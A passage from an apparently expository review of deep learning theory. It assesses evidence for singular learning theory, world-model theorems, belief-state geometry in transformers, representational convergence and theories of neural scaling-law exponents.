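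The "Bayesian antecedent hypothesis" is that every switch in gradient training has a matching Bayesian switch, though the reverse need not hold. The observed switches fit this, except for two where the analysis was inconclusive. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if the constant terms are ignored, any switch to a solution with lower loss and a higher learning coefficient has a Bayesian match at some sample size $n$.

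### Stages in small transformers

In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked for similar changes in two transformers. One was a language model with about 3 million parameters. The other had about 50,000 parameters and learned regression, predicting the next output from a prompt of inputs and outputs linked by a hidden linear rule. They estimated the coefficient throughout training, divided each run wherever the estimate leveled off, and then looked for changes in what the model was doing.

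| Stage | Language model | Regression transformer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Predicts from the current token alone (steps 0–900) | Ignores the examples in its prompt (0–1,000) |
| 2 | Learns common short phrases (900–6,500) | Learns from the examples (1,000–40,000) |
| 3 | Starts to form an induction circuit (6,500–8,500) | Becomes worse at handling unusually large inputs (40,000–126,000) |
| 4 | Completes the circuit (8,500–17,000) | Continues to get worse at this (126,000–320,000) |
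| 5 | No change found | No change found |

An induction circuit is a set of attention heads that continues repeated patterns. For example, if "Harry Potter" has already appeared in a text, the circuit makes "Potter" more likely after the next "Harry".

The estimator contains no information about phrases or induction, so the rough match between the boundaries and these changes is impressive. Hoogland and colleagues found similar divisions when they repeated training with different random seeds. In the regression transformer, standard measures of curvature did not show clear boundaries. But Hoogland and colleagues identified the stages after the runs had finished, then searched many measurements for something that changed in each one. They call their results preliminary and say that nobody has yet shown a causal link.

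A boundary in the curve also doesn't mean that the circuit appeared at that moment. The heads that later formed the language model's induction circuit had already begun working together in stage 2. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, cites a controlled experiment in which many heads learned induction gradually and their combined effect produced the sudden change in the model's performance.

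The coefficient also fell during stage 3 of the language model and stages 3 and 4 of the regression transformer, although in the standard account each switch lowers the loss and raises complexity. A fall can reduce the free energy if the loss stays the same, but Hoogland and colleagues say a full explanation is an open problem. Because the theory permits both rises and falls, it needs to specify when each will happen.

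### From memorizing to generalizing

Falling complexity is easiest to study in grokking, where a network fits its training data early but generalizes only much later. Cullen, Estan-Ruiz and colleagues (2026), in *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory*, trained small networks to add numbers modulo a prime $p$, as on a clock with $p$ hours. Averaged over 100 random seeds, the coefficient estimated from training data alone rose to a peak, then fell as accuracy on new sums improved. However, a standard measure of total curvature rose and fell with the coefficient until the transition was nearly over, so the coefficient added little information during the transition.

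The training set stayed the same size, so the free-energy formula can't predict when the network's solution changes. Cullen and colleagues say this clearly. They use the theory to rank the two solutions and attribute the timing to the dynamics of gradient descent.

They also derived a coefficient of $\frac{1}{2}K(3p-1)$ for a typical generalizing solution with $K$ hidden neurons, and found that the final estimates grew linearly with both $K$ and $p$, consistent with the formula. This is a weak test because half the number of parameters, $\frac{3}{2}Kp$, also grows linearly with both. In their main experiment, with $p = 53$ and $K = 1{,}024$, the formula gives 80,896 and half the parameter count is 81,408.

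Their formula for the memorizing solution gives at most 27,136, which would make memorizing the simpler of the two. The formulas did not predict the measured fall, but this figure does not contradict it, because it treats the first layer as frozen and a trained network may use fewer distinct neurons than it has.

### Predictions about training examples

Work on the influence of training data offers better examples of advance prediction. The influence of one example on another is how much the loss on the second would change if the first had more weight in training. Classical methods treat this as fixed. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, reasoned that a Bayesian learner in the middle of a switch has a share $\pi$ of its probability on one solution and $1-\pi$ on the other. This adds a term to the influence whose size is

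$$\pi(1-\pi)\,(a_1 - a_2)(b_1 - b_2)$$

where $a_1$ and $a_2$ are the average losses on the first example under the two solutions, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are those on the second. The term is largest when $\pi = 1/2$. Influence should therefore be able to spike during a switch, or even change sign.

In a two-layer linear network that learned the features of eight living things, training on "dog" helped the network learn "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, then hindered it while it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" gave a similar pattern. But Lee and colleagues displayed results from the sampler settings that best matched the retraining results, and they could derive similar curves from the known equations for linear networks, without singular learning theory.

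In Pythia-14M, a 14-million-parameter language model, the influence between tokens in repeated patterns peaked at around 30,000 training steps, in line with earlier research on when the model's induction circuit is strongest. The main results did not change much across the sampler settings tested. In a second run with more frequent measurements, the heads' own induction scores began to rise just before the influence did, so the rise in influence did not give early warning.

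Lee and colleagues then tested whether influence could show when extra training on repeated patterns would help induction heads form. They trained copies of a 3-million-parameter transformer with the same starting weights and data order, but made these patterns count four times as much during different 500-step windows. Early windows, when the measured influence suggested interference, delayed the induction heads or prevented them from forming properly. Windows after step 4,000, when influence was becoming more favorable, produced induction heads as early as step 5,000, compared with about 7,000 in the ordinary run. This is good causal evidence that timing matters and that influence tracks it, but they needed measurements from a complete ordinary run to identify the windows that would work.

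Wang and Murfet used the theory to decide how to change the training data. They estimated how giving more weight to each example would affect parts of a model, then worked backward to find the example weights that should produce a desired change. In a 3-million-parameter language model, this let them speed up, delay or prevent the formation of the induction circuit.

Wang and Murfet also trained transformers to classify sequences of brackets. A model could check that the brackets were properly nested or just count whether there were equal numbers of each kind, and both methods worked perfectly on the training data. According to the theory, raising the learning coefficient of one solution should make the other more likely. Wang and Murfet calculated which sequences would do this, retrained the models with adjusted data, and changed the proportion that learned each method. Many of the selected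 sequences were almost properly nested or had almost equal numbers of each bracket, so someone who understood the two methods might have chosen them without the theory. Still, Wang and Murfet derived the intervention before testing it on models trained by gradient descent.

### Larger models

The largest models in these tests are the Pythia language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. In *Compressibility Measures Complexity*, Urdshals, Lau and colleagues (2025) rounded the parameters more and more coarsely until the loss had risen by 0.5. A solution with a lower coefficient has more nearby parameter settings with similarly low loss, so it should tolerate coarser rounding. Over much of training, the precision needed rose almost linearly with the estimated coefficient ($R^2 = 0.98$, where 1 is a perfect fit).

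This check is useful because it doesn't rely on the sampler being right. But the fits left out some checkpoints, and a close correlation is less surprising because both quantities increased during training. Urdshals and colleagues also say their estimates are sensitive to the sampler's settings and probably differ from the true coefficients. The experiment supports the coefficient as a measure of complexity in large models, but it did not test whether the theory can predict a change in a large model's solution.

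### From examples to training steps

The main theoretical objection is that singular learning theory describes Bayesian learning, which considers every solution at once, while developers train networks by gradient descent, which follows a single path and can get stuck. One reply is that, under some conditions, the noise in small-batch gradient descent makes it approximate sampling from a posterior. Wang and Murfet cite evidence that gradient descent tends to find solutions with high posterior probability, but they call this "a hypothesis rather than a theorem". Lee and colleagues describe the link between the two kinds of learning as the main theoretical gap in their work.

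*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* (2026) gives a more cautious reply by treating the neighborhood of each training checkpoint as a "local Bayesian model". The estimates then describe the current network, whether or not it reached that state by anything like Bayesian learning. This justifies using the coefficient to measure the network, but it gives up the part of the theory that would predict how the network will change next.

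None of these experiments used the free-energy formula to forecast the step at which gradient descent would switch solutions. Such a forecast would require knowing the loss and coefficient of the next solution before the network reached it, and estimating how long gradient descent would take to get there.

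## Do different networks form the same internal representations?

Forecasting a network's next solution would be easier if theory could specify what any capable system must contain, however it was trained. Several formalisms are meant to do this. Some theorems imply that a competent agent must have learned a model of its environment. A theory of prediction gives the exact shape that a network's internal activity should form on simple data. The most ambitious claim is that very different networks come to represent the world in the same way.

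### World models in competent agents

A world model here means an approximation of an environment's transition probabilities, the chances that a given action in one state leads to another state. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) traces the idea that competence requires a world model to the "good regulator" theorem of 1970, according to which every good regulator of a system must be a model of it. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) objects that the 1970 proof showed only that, under strong assumptions, a regulator that minimizes the entropy of its environment follows a deterministic policy, which the 1970 paper then interpreted as a model.

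Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, proved a modern version for agents that make a single decision, such as a diagnosis, that doesn't affect the environment. If an agent still decides well after any of a large set of changes to the environment, one can work out from its decisions which variables cause which. To do this, one mixes the changes in different proportions and finds the mixtures at which the best decision flips. Richens and Everitt tested this method on 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden yes-or-no variables.

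Richens and colleagues then covered agents that act over many steps. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, all visible, that its probabilities never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent follows a deterministic policy and accepts any goal made of up to $n$ subgoals in order. On every such goal, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible. Anyone who can query the policy can then estimate each transition probability $p$ with an error of at most

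$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

To see how the extraction works, suppose that pulling a lever opens a gate with an unknown probability $p$. The agent succeeds if it steps left and the gate then opens at most $k$ times in 100 pulls, or if it steps right and the gate then opens more than $k$ times. An optimal agent picks the direction more likely to succeed. If $p$ is 0.3, it steps right for every $k$ up to 29 and left from 30 onward, so the switching point gives an estimate of $p$. With $\delta = 0.1$, the bound on the error is about 0.07 for goals of depth 101 and 0.007 for goals of depth 10,001. Richens and colleagues also proved that an agent whose goals concern only the next state need not have a model.

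Unlike the theorems behind utility functions, this one assumes only that the agent succeeds, not that its preferences are consistent. But the goals in the proof are in effect bets on $p$, so it is not very surprising that an agent that always picks good bets must know the odds. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and can't see the whole environment. The extended theorem holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, which Cifuentes calls "somewhat counterintuitive". In that case, the agent can pick the right bet and then move at random. If the goals referred only to what the agent can observe, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world.

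The theorem implies only that the policy contains enough information for someone else to reconstruct a model, not that the agent uses such a model to plan.

### Tests in mazes and simulated robots

Richens and colleagues tested their method in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Their agents failed completely on some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to these agents. The average error of the extracted model still fell at about the rate the bound suggests as agents learned to handle longer goals.

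*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that the guarantee cannot apply to almost any real agent if goals can be arbitrarily long. When an agent is less than optimal and chooses actions from the current state alone, its small shortfalls compound over many subgoals, so for any fixed limit on failure, some goal is deep enough that the agent will exceed it. Lu and colleagues therefore look for individual transitions that an agent must have modeled well. In a maze with 625 states, their agent moved almost optimally when a key and a door lay on transitions that passed their check, but often got stuck in loops when a pen and paper lay on transitions that failed it.

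Their check requires knowing the true probability, or a good estimate of it, beforehand. Their agents also planned with an explicit model built from past data, so the experiments tested the extraction method, not whether a network forms a model without being given one.

Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, addressed that question with networks that had no built-in model and learned only Q-values, the reward estimates of Q-learning. For a goal $g$, these should satisfy

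$$Q_g(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\,\big[r_g(s') + \gamma V_g(s')\big]$$

where $V_g$ is the value of a state. Normally, training finds the values that fit the world. Letcher and colleagues held the values fixed and solved for the world, $P$. If an action leads to either a room worth 10 or a room worth 2, and the network values the action at 8, it is treating the first room as 75% likely. With more possible outcomes, the calculation generally needs more goals.

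One network learned to control Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, by training on four goals, all about the position of its fingertip. Its Q-values were rough, with a normalized error of 0.57, but the extracted model had an error of only 0.00012. A policy trained entirely inside that model then reached target velocities almost optimally, although the network's training had never rewarded velocity. Across networks of different sizes, those that earned more reward had more accurate models, with a rank correlation of −0.98 between reward and model error.

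In MountainCar, where a car must build up speed to climb a hill, one agent trained on positions and another on velocities. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the real dynamics. The agents had apparently learned the same dynamics, including some of the same mistakes, though the extraction method may have caused some of the shared error.

This is good evidence that world models form in small, fully visible environments. Letcher and colleagues have not tried very large environments, and nobody appears to have tested the theorem on language-model agents. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026) cites the theorem as a reason to train a language model to simulate websites, terminals and other environments. It treats the theorem as established for language-model agents without testing it.

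### Beliefs as points in a triangle

World-model theorems don't determine how a network stores what it knows. Computational mechanics, a theory physicists developed to study the limits of prediction, suggests how networks that predict sequences might do this. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used the theory to calculate a pattern and then looked for that pattern inside a transformer.

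The theory starts from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. One of their examples repeats 0, then 1, then a random bit. An observer who arrives in the middle gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. Seeing a 1 rules out the position that always emits 0. The fixed 1 is twice as likely as the random bit to have produced it, so the random bit comes next with probability 2/3 and the 0 with probability 1/3. If a second 1 follows, it must have been the random bit, and the observer knows that 0 is next. In general, a belief $\eta$, written as a row of probabilities, changes after a symbol $x$ to

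$$\eta' = \frac{\eta\, T^{(x)}}{\eta\, T^{(x)} \mathbf{1}}$$

where each entry of $T^{(x)}$ is the probability of emitting $x$ while moving from one hidden state to another, and the denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

The main experiment used a process called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three symbols. An observer's belief about the current state consists of three probabilities that add up to 1, so it corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one state. No symbol reveals the state for certain, so the belief keeps changing. Each symbol maps the triangle to a smaller, distorted copy inside itself, and the next symbol does the same to that copy. The reachable beliefs therefore form a fractal, which researchers can compute before training a network.

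Shai and colleagues trained a transformer on Mess3 sequences and recorded its residual stream, a list of 64 numbers that each layer adds to. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional projection of this activity that best matched the correct beliefs, and the projected points formed the fractal. The fractal emerged gradually during training. It also appeared when they fitted the regression on 20% of the data and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, all the points collapsed to the center of the triangle, so the regression had not imposed the shape by itself.

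Few predictions about the inside of a network have been this specific. The theory fixed the position of every point, and the researchers could adjust only the linear map. However, the Mess3 experiment does not rule out that a network tracks only the probabilities of the next symbol, because in Mess3 those probabilities have much the same geometry as the beliefs.

A second process emits two random bits and then a third that is 1 only if they differ. It gives a better test because many of its 36 belief states imply the same odds for the next symbol but different odds for later ones, so an optimal predictor still has to tell them apart. Distances between the network's representations matched distances between beliefs ($R^2 = 0.95$) much better than distances between next-symbol odds ($R^2 = 0.31$). This time no single layer contained the pattern, so Shai and colleagues had to combine all the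 layers to find it. The theory allows this but doesn't predict which layers will contain the pattern.

Optimal prediction also doesn't require the map to be linear. A hand-built transformer solves the second process perfectly without representing the beliefs linearly. The linear pattern is therefore a finding about networks trained by gradient descent.

### From toy processes to language models

These processes had three to five hidden states and at most three symbols. The beliefs needed to predict natural language would have far more dimensions than any residual stream, so a language model could store them only in compressed form. Real models are also imperfect predictors, as the tests of Bayesian behavior in prompts showed. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) starts to account for such departures by working out how attention changes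 the ideal geometry. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the approach to interacting agents.

*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) looked for triangles and their higher-dimensional equivalents in large pretrained language models. A sparse autoencoder splits a network's activity into many components, only a few of which are active at once. Groups of components can form a triangle just by covering different parts of an ordinary variable, so the researchers also checked whether position in the triangle helped predict the model's behavior and whether changing that position had the expected effect. Only one group passed both checks. Nobody had calculated its shape in advance, so it is much weaker support for the theory than the fractal.

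Some evidence from board games suggests otherwise. *Beliefs in feedback* cites work that recovered the board from the activity of a transformer trained on Othello. But *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) found that when such models extrapolate from a small amount of new data, they tend to rely on which next moves are legal. Two different boards can allow the same moves, and an optimal predictor has to distinguish them. The findings are compatible if a network stores the whole board but relies mostly on the legal moves when it learns something new. In that case, finding a world model inside a network would not show how the network will generalize.

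### When two representations must match

John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has argued for the natural abstraction hypothesis, which is the idea that the structure of the world favors certain summaries and that most capable systems will learn to use them. For example, a gas contains an enormous number of molecules, but its temperature and pressure capture nearly everything about it that matters at a distance.

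Wentworth and David Lorell later made the idea precise. A summary is natural if the parts it describes are independent once the summary is known, and if each part alone is enough to work out the summary. For example, a thousand tosses of a bent coin can be split into two halves, with the coin's bias as the summary. Given the bias, one half carries no information about the other, and either half is enough to estimate the bias closely.

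Suppose two agents agree on all predictions about the tosses, and each uses a natural summary. Fixing the first agent's summary makes the halves independent. The second agent's summary can be computed from either half alone, so the two results are then independent but always equal, which is possible only if both are constant. The first summary therefore determines the second, and by the same argument the second determines the first. With real data, both conditions and the conclusion hold only approximately. The proof does not establish that most useful concepts meet the conditions or that gradient descent finds the ones that do. It also does not produce a number to compare with a trained network.

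Identifiability theorems are closer to practice. They give conditions under which the data, or a model's predictions, determine its internal representation up to some simple change. One applies to the last step of a language model, which gives token $y$ after text $x$ a probability proportional to $e^{f(x)\cdot g(y)}$, where $f(x)$ represents the text and $g(y)$ the token. The log-odds between $y$ and a reference token $y_0$ are

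$$f(x)\cdot\big(g(y)-g(y_0)\big)$$

If two models of the same width always make the same predictions, these numbers are equal for every text and token. With enough varied tokens, one model's $f$ must then be a fixed matrix times the other's. That matrix can stretch some directions and shrink others, so texts that are close together under one model's $f$ may not be under the other's. The theorem also covers only the final layer, and separately trained models never make exactly the same predictions.

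*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (2024) proves that a network that performs optimally on many classification tasks at once must represent the underlying factors in the data separately, provided the tasks together cover all of those factors.

### The Platonic representation hypothesis

The broadest claim of convergence came from observation. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh et al., 2024) proposed that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". It argued that a photograph and its caption both record the same scene, so vision models and language models should represent it more similarly as they grow. The evidence was that more capable language models had representations more similar to those of vision models.

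*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) showed that much of this trend depends on the similarity measure. Global measures compare the whole pattern of distances between inputs, while local measures compare only which inputs are closest to each other. Mutual nearest neighbors, a local measure, takes each captioned photograph, lists the ten closest photographs in the vision model and the ten closest captions in the language model, and counts how many items appear on both lists.

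Larger models can score higher on global measures of similarity for reasons unrelated to what they learned. Random points in a space with many dimensions are all nearly the same distance apart, so two unrelated sets of points look alike. Researchers also usually compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, and deeper models have more pairs of layers that could match by chance.

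To correct for both problems, Gröger and colleagues repeatedly shuffled the pairing between photographs and captions and recalculated the best match. If $\tau$ is the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceed, a real score $s$ becomes $(s-\tau)/(1-\tau)$, or zero if it is below $\tau$. For example, if $\tau$ is 0.5, a score of 0.6 becomes 0.2. They applied this correction to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using 1,024 captioned images. The table shows how strongly similarity correlated with the language model's capability, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

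| Measure | Type | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear centered kernel alignment | Global | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Global | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbors | Local | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |

After the correction, global similarity no longer rose systematically with model scale. The models increasingly agreed about which inputs were neighbors but not about how far apart they were, even at close range. The same pattern appeared between language models and video models, though only the larger video models showed the local trend. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared neighborhoods. They chose this version after seeing the results, so it needs new tests. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) adds that the global and local measures differ in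 what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

None of the theorems above predicts this pattern. The identifiability argument doesn't apply because vision models and language models make different predictions. Even if it did apply, it would not guarantee shared neighborhoods. Simon and colleagues list shared representations among the universal phenomena that a theory of deep learning should explain, and Gröger and colleagues call the difference between local and global convergence the key open question.

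There is also no consensus about what the networks would be converging on, according to *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026), which points out that measured similarity depends on the test inputs as well as the models. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that similarity does not show that networks represent reality, because they may have learned the same spurious correlation. If most photographs of cows show them in fields, and most captions about cows mention grass, a vision model and a language model could both represent cows as similar to meadows even if neither has learned what a cow is.

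## Could theory have forecast how fast AI improved?

The maximal update parameterization gives engineers the settings for a larger network, and theories of representation describe what the network may contain, but neither forecasts how well it will perform. The best performance forecasts come from scaling laws, which relate a model's loss to its size, its data or the computation used to train it. Researchers found these laws by experiment, and theorists have been trying to derive them ever since.

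### Laws fitted to experiments

Scaling laws are usually power laws, of the form $L \propto x^{-\alpha}$. Whenever the resource $x$ doubles, the loss falls by the same percentage, and the scaling exponent $\alpha$ sets that percentage. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters and found

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{0.076}, \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

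where $N$ is the number of parameters, $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $N_c$ and $D_c$ are constants. Each equation holds when the other resource is plentiful. Doubling the parameters lowers the loss by 5%, so halving the loss takes about 9,000 times as many. For a given number of parameters, it made little difference whether the network was deep or wide.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted the exponents to their measurements. They compared their equations to the ideal gas law, which describes a gas as a whole rather than its individual molecules. They wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of the equations.

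Kaplan and colleagues also used the equations to advise developers. Training takes about $6ND$ arithmetic operations, so a fixed compute budget allows either a large model trained on little text or a small one trained on more. For a tenfold larger budget, they recommended 5.5 times the parameters but only 1.8 times the data. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this seems odd, since the loss falls faster with data than with parameters. Kaplan and colleagues justified it on the grounds that larger models need fewer tokens to reach the same loss.

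The equations in "Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" implied that data had to grow as the 0.54 power of computation to avoid overfitting, but under the paper's training advice it grew only as about the 0.27 power. The paper concluded that its scaling laws must break down at around a trillion parameters, give or take a factor of ten.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) used over 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and training data should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each for ten times the computation. The paper traced the earlier error by Kaplan and colleagues partly to the learning rate, which engineers lower toward the end of a run to reduce the loss. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule for every model and read off losses partway through, so short runs looked worse than they would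 have with a schedule designed to end there. Many of their models were also very small, and the relationship between computation and the best loss bends slightly at larger sizes.

One of Hoffmann and colleagues' three methods fitted the equation

$$L(N,D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $E$ is the unpredictability of text itself, which no model can remove. They then tested their advice. DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion parameters and had trained on 300 billion tokens. With the same computation, they trained Chinchilla, which had 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tasks.

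This was an advance prediction that contradicted the rival forecast, but it came from extrapolating a fit. Kaplan and colleagues' fits had held very well across several orders of magnitude, yet they led developers to build models that were too large for their data.

### Theories of the exponent

A theory should explain why the loss follows a power law and give its exponent. *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold* (Sharma and Kaplan, 2020) proposed a theory based on the data's intrinsic dimension $d$, the number of independent ways in which the data vary. For example, photographs of a single face might have a million pixels but vary mainly in lighting, angle and expression.

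In their account, a network divides the space of possible inputs into small regions and makes a simple approximation in each. If the regions have width $s$, covering the space takes about $s^{-d}$ of them, and the number of regions is proportional to the number of parameters $N$. A flat approximation to a smooth curve has an error proportional to $s^2$, so the squared error is proportional to $s^4$, which gives

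$$L \propto N^{-4/d}$$

Halving the width of the regions cuts the loss 16-fold. This takes 4 times as many parameters in two dimensions and about a quadrillion times as many in 50.

The formula worked well when Sharma and Kaplan generated data with random "teacher" networks whose dimension they controlled. For GPT-type language models, the measured exponent of 0.076 implies a dimension of about 53, but Sharma and Kaplan measured a dimension of at least 90. The theory allows for this gap, because $4/d$ is only a lower limit on the exponent when the data have extra structure. But at $d = 90$ the limit is 0.044, which would have been a poor forecast. They also measured the dimension from the activity of trained networks, so nobody could have known it before training one.

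*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) worked out when the dimension should matter. As a small model gets more data, the gap between its loss and the floor should shrink in proportion to $1/D$, where $D$ is the amount of data, whatever the data or architecture. A similar rule applies to a very wide network as its width grows on a fixed dataset. Experiments in the paper supported this exponent of 1. The dimension should matter in the more useful cases, where a large model gets more data or a model with plenty of data gets more parameters. In those cases the theory again fitted artificial data, but the paper describes the relationship on standard image collections as "less clear".

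Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, started from skills instead. They supposed that predicting text requires many separate skills or facts, which a network either has or lacks, and that the $k$-th most common one is useful with probability

$$p_k \propto k^{-(\alpha+1)}$$

A network that has learned the first $n$ skills still makes errors wherever it needs a later one, and adding up the probabilities of needing each later skill gives a loss proportional to $n^{-\alpha}$. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the scaling exponent for parameters is $\alpha$. If a network must see each skill a fixed number of times to learn it, the scaling exponent for data is $\alpha/(\alpha+1)$. Hutter had published a similar model of learning from data in 2021.

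The loss should therefore fall more slowly with data than with parameters, but Kaplan and colleagues found the reverse. Under the theory, their parameter exponent of 0.076 implies a data exponent of 0.071, well below the 0.095 they measured. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) likewise finds that the theory usually underestimates how fast the loss falls with more training steps.

Michaud and colleagues also looked for the skills themselves. They took 10,000 tokens that a small Pythia model predicted well and grouped them by the parameters each prediction depended on. One group, for example, contained continuations of number sequences. Group sizes should have fallen off with a power of −1.08, and the measured power was −1.24, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The agreement is weaker than it looks because the scaling exponent is the amount by which the power's magnitude exceeds 1. The measurement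 therefore implies an exponent of 0.24, nearly three times the actual 0.083.

Theorists can calculate the error exactly for some models simpler than transformers. *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model* (Enoch and Dohmatob, 2026) does this for a model that predicts each word from the previous word alone, and its curves closely match results on real text. But according to *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), no rigorous theory of scaling laws yet covers transformers or attention.

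### An exponent calculated from text

*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a real prediction. Its theory uses two properties of the text and covers the case where data, not model size or computation, limits performance.

The first is how far apart two tokens can be and still be related. If a story mentions a dog, "bark" becomes more likely in the next few words, and is still slightly more likely 50 words later. For each distance $n$, Cagnetta and colleagues compared how often each pair of tokens occurs $n$ places apart with how often it would if the tokens were unrelated. The strongest pattern in these differences weakened roughly as $n^{-\beta}$.

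A finite sample of text also contains chance patterns, whose strength is about $1/\sqrt{P}$ for $P$ tokens. A real pattern is detectable only if it is stronger than that:

$$n^{-\beta} > P^{-1/2}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n < n^*(P) \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$$

A model trained on $P$ tokens can learn to use context only up to a horizon of about $n^*$ tokens back, because the data are too noisy for it to learn how anything further back matters.

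The second property is how much context helps. Even a perfect predictor that sees only the last $n$ tokens has some average loss $H_n$, and this falls toward its final value $H_\infty$ as $n^{-\gamma}$. If the model makes good use of everything within its horizon, its loss is about $H_{n^*}$. Substituting the horizon gives

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto (n^*)^{-\gamma} \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}$$

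For TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by language models, $\beta$ was 0.88 and $\gamma$ was 0.325, which gives a predicted exponent of $0.325/(2 \times 0.88) = 0.185$ (±0.013). Ten times as much text should extend the horizon 3.7-fold and reduce the avoidable part of the loss by about 35%. For WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141 (±0.025).

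Cagnetta and colleagues then trained GPT-2-style transformers on different amounts of each text and measured how fast the loss fell. The table gives the predicted ranges and the 95% intervals for the measured exponents, which depend on how many points of the learning curve the fit includes.

| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 0.172–0.198 | 0.116–0.166 |
| Measured, first 5 points | 0.177–0.195 | 0.132–0.155 |
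| Measured, first 8 points | 0.173–0.185 | 0.147–0.161 |
| Measured, first 12 points | 0.149–0.175 | not available |

The measured exponent for TinyStories gradually falls as the fit includes more points. This is consistent with the theory, because a model doesn't benefit from a horizon longer than its context window.

A stricter test plotted loss against the amount of data separately for each context length $n$. These curves look quite different, but if the theory is right, multiplying each loss by $n^{\gamma}$ and dividing each amount of data by $n^{2\beta}$ should put them all on a single curve. This worked for the GPT-2-style models. For a LLaMA-style model trained on TinyStories, the curves lined up best with $\beta$ between 0.6 and 0.7, outside the measured range. A value of 0.65 would raise the predicted exponent to 0.25, yet the model's loss still agreed with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues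 do not explain this.

Cagnetta and colleagues fitted no part of the prediction to the curve of loss against data, so it counts for more than the earlier theories. But the prediction depended on trained models as well as text. Measuring $\gamma$ directly would require counting every possible context, and there are far too many, so they estimated it from the models' losses. Different architectures gave similar values, which suggests that $\gamma$ is a property of the text. For WikiText, though, the estimate of $\gamma$ rests on only three context lengths, and $\beta$ comes from distances up to 32 tokens, because correlations fall at a different rate beyond that.

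The tests were also small. The GPT-2-style models had 98 to 600 million parameters, and their horizons reached only a few tens of tokens, about the length of a few sentences. Leading models train on trillions of tokens and can process contexts of over 100,000 tokens. The theory predicts the slope of the curve but not its height, and it does not predict the effect of adding parameters.

Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, propose a rival theory of large models. They argue that the exponent for data is always about 1/3, whatever the text, and attribute this to softmax, the function that turns a network's outputs into probabilities. As the model becomes more confident, its gradients shrink, which slows learning to this rate. By their account, the exponents of 0.14 to 0.19 describe early training, before predictions become confident. For the Chinchilla experiments, Hoffmann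 and colleagues reported a data exponent of 0.28. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), which partly reconstructed their data and refitted the equation, got 0.37.

The disagreement matters to anyone paying for data, because ten times as much text would remove 28% of the avoidable loss with an exponent of 0.141, but 54% with an exponent of 1/3. Liu and Gore's value of 1/3 fits several families of models, but people already knew those models' losses, and the range from 0.28 to 0.37 is wide enough to fit many other theories too. In April 2026, Simon and colleagues judged that no framework could yet robustly predict exponents in advance across realistic settings, though they cited Cagnetta and colleagues' work as progress.

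### Why a predictable loss left abilities unpredictable

Even a perfect theory of loss would not have predicted when a model could debug a program. Kaplan and colleagues warned of this in 2020. They compared loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which inventions produced it.

The skills theory suggests how a model can gain abilities abruptly while its average loss falls smoothly. Suppose a skill matters for one token in a million, and learning it reduces the loss on that token by 5 bits. The average loss falls by only 0.000005 bits, too little to notice, but the model gains a new ability. Michaud and colleagues reproduced the effect with 500 parity problems, some much more common in the training data than others. Each problem used only three bits, so gradient descent could solve it. The network learned each problem abruptly but at different times, and the overall loss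 fell along a smooth power law.

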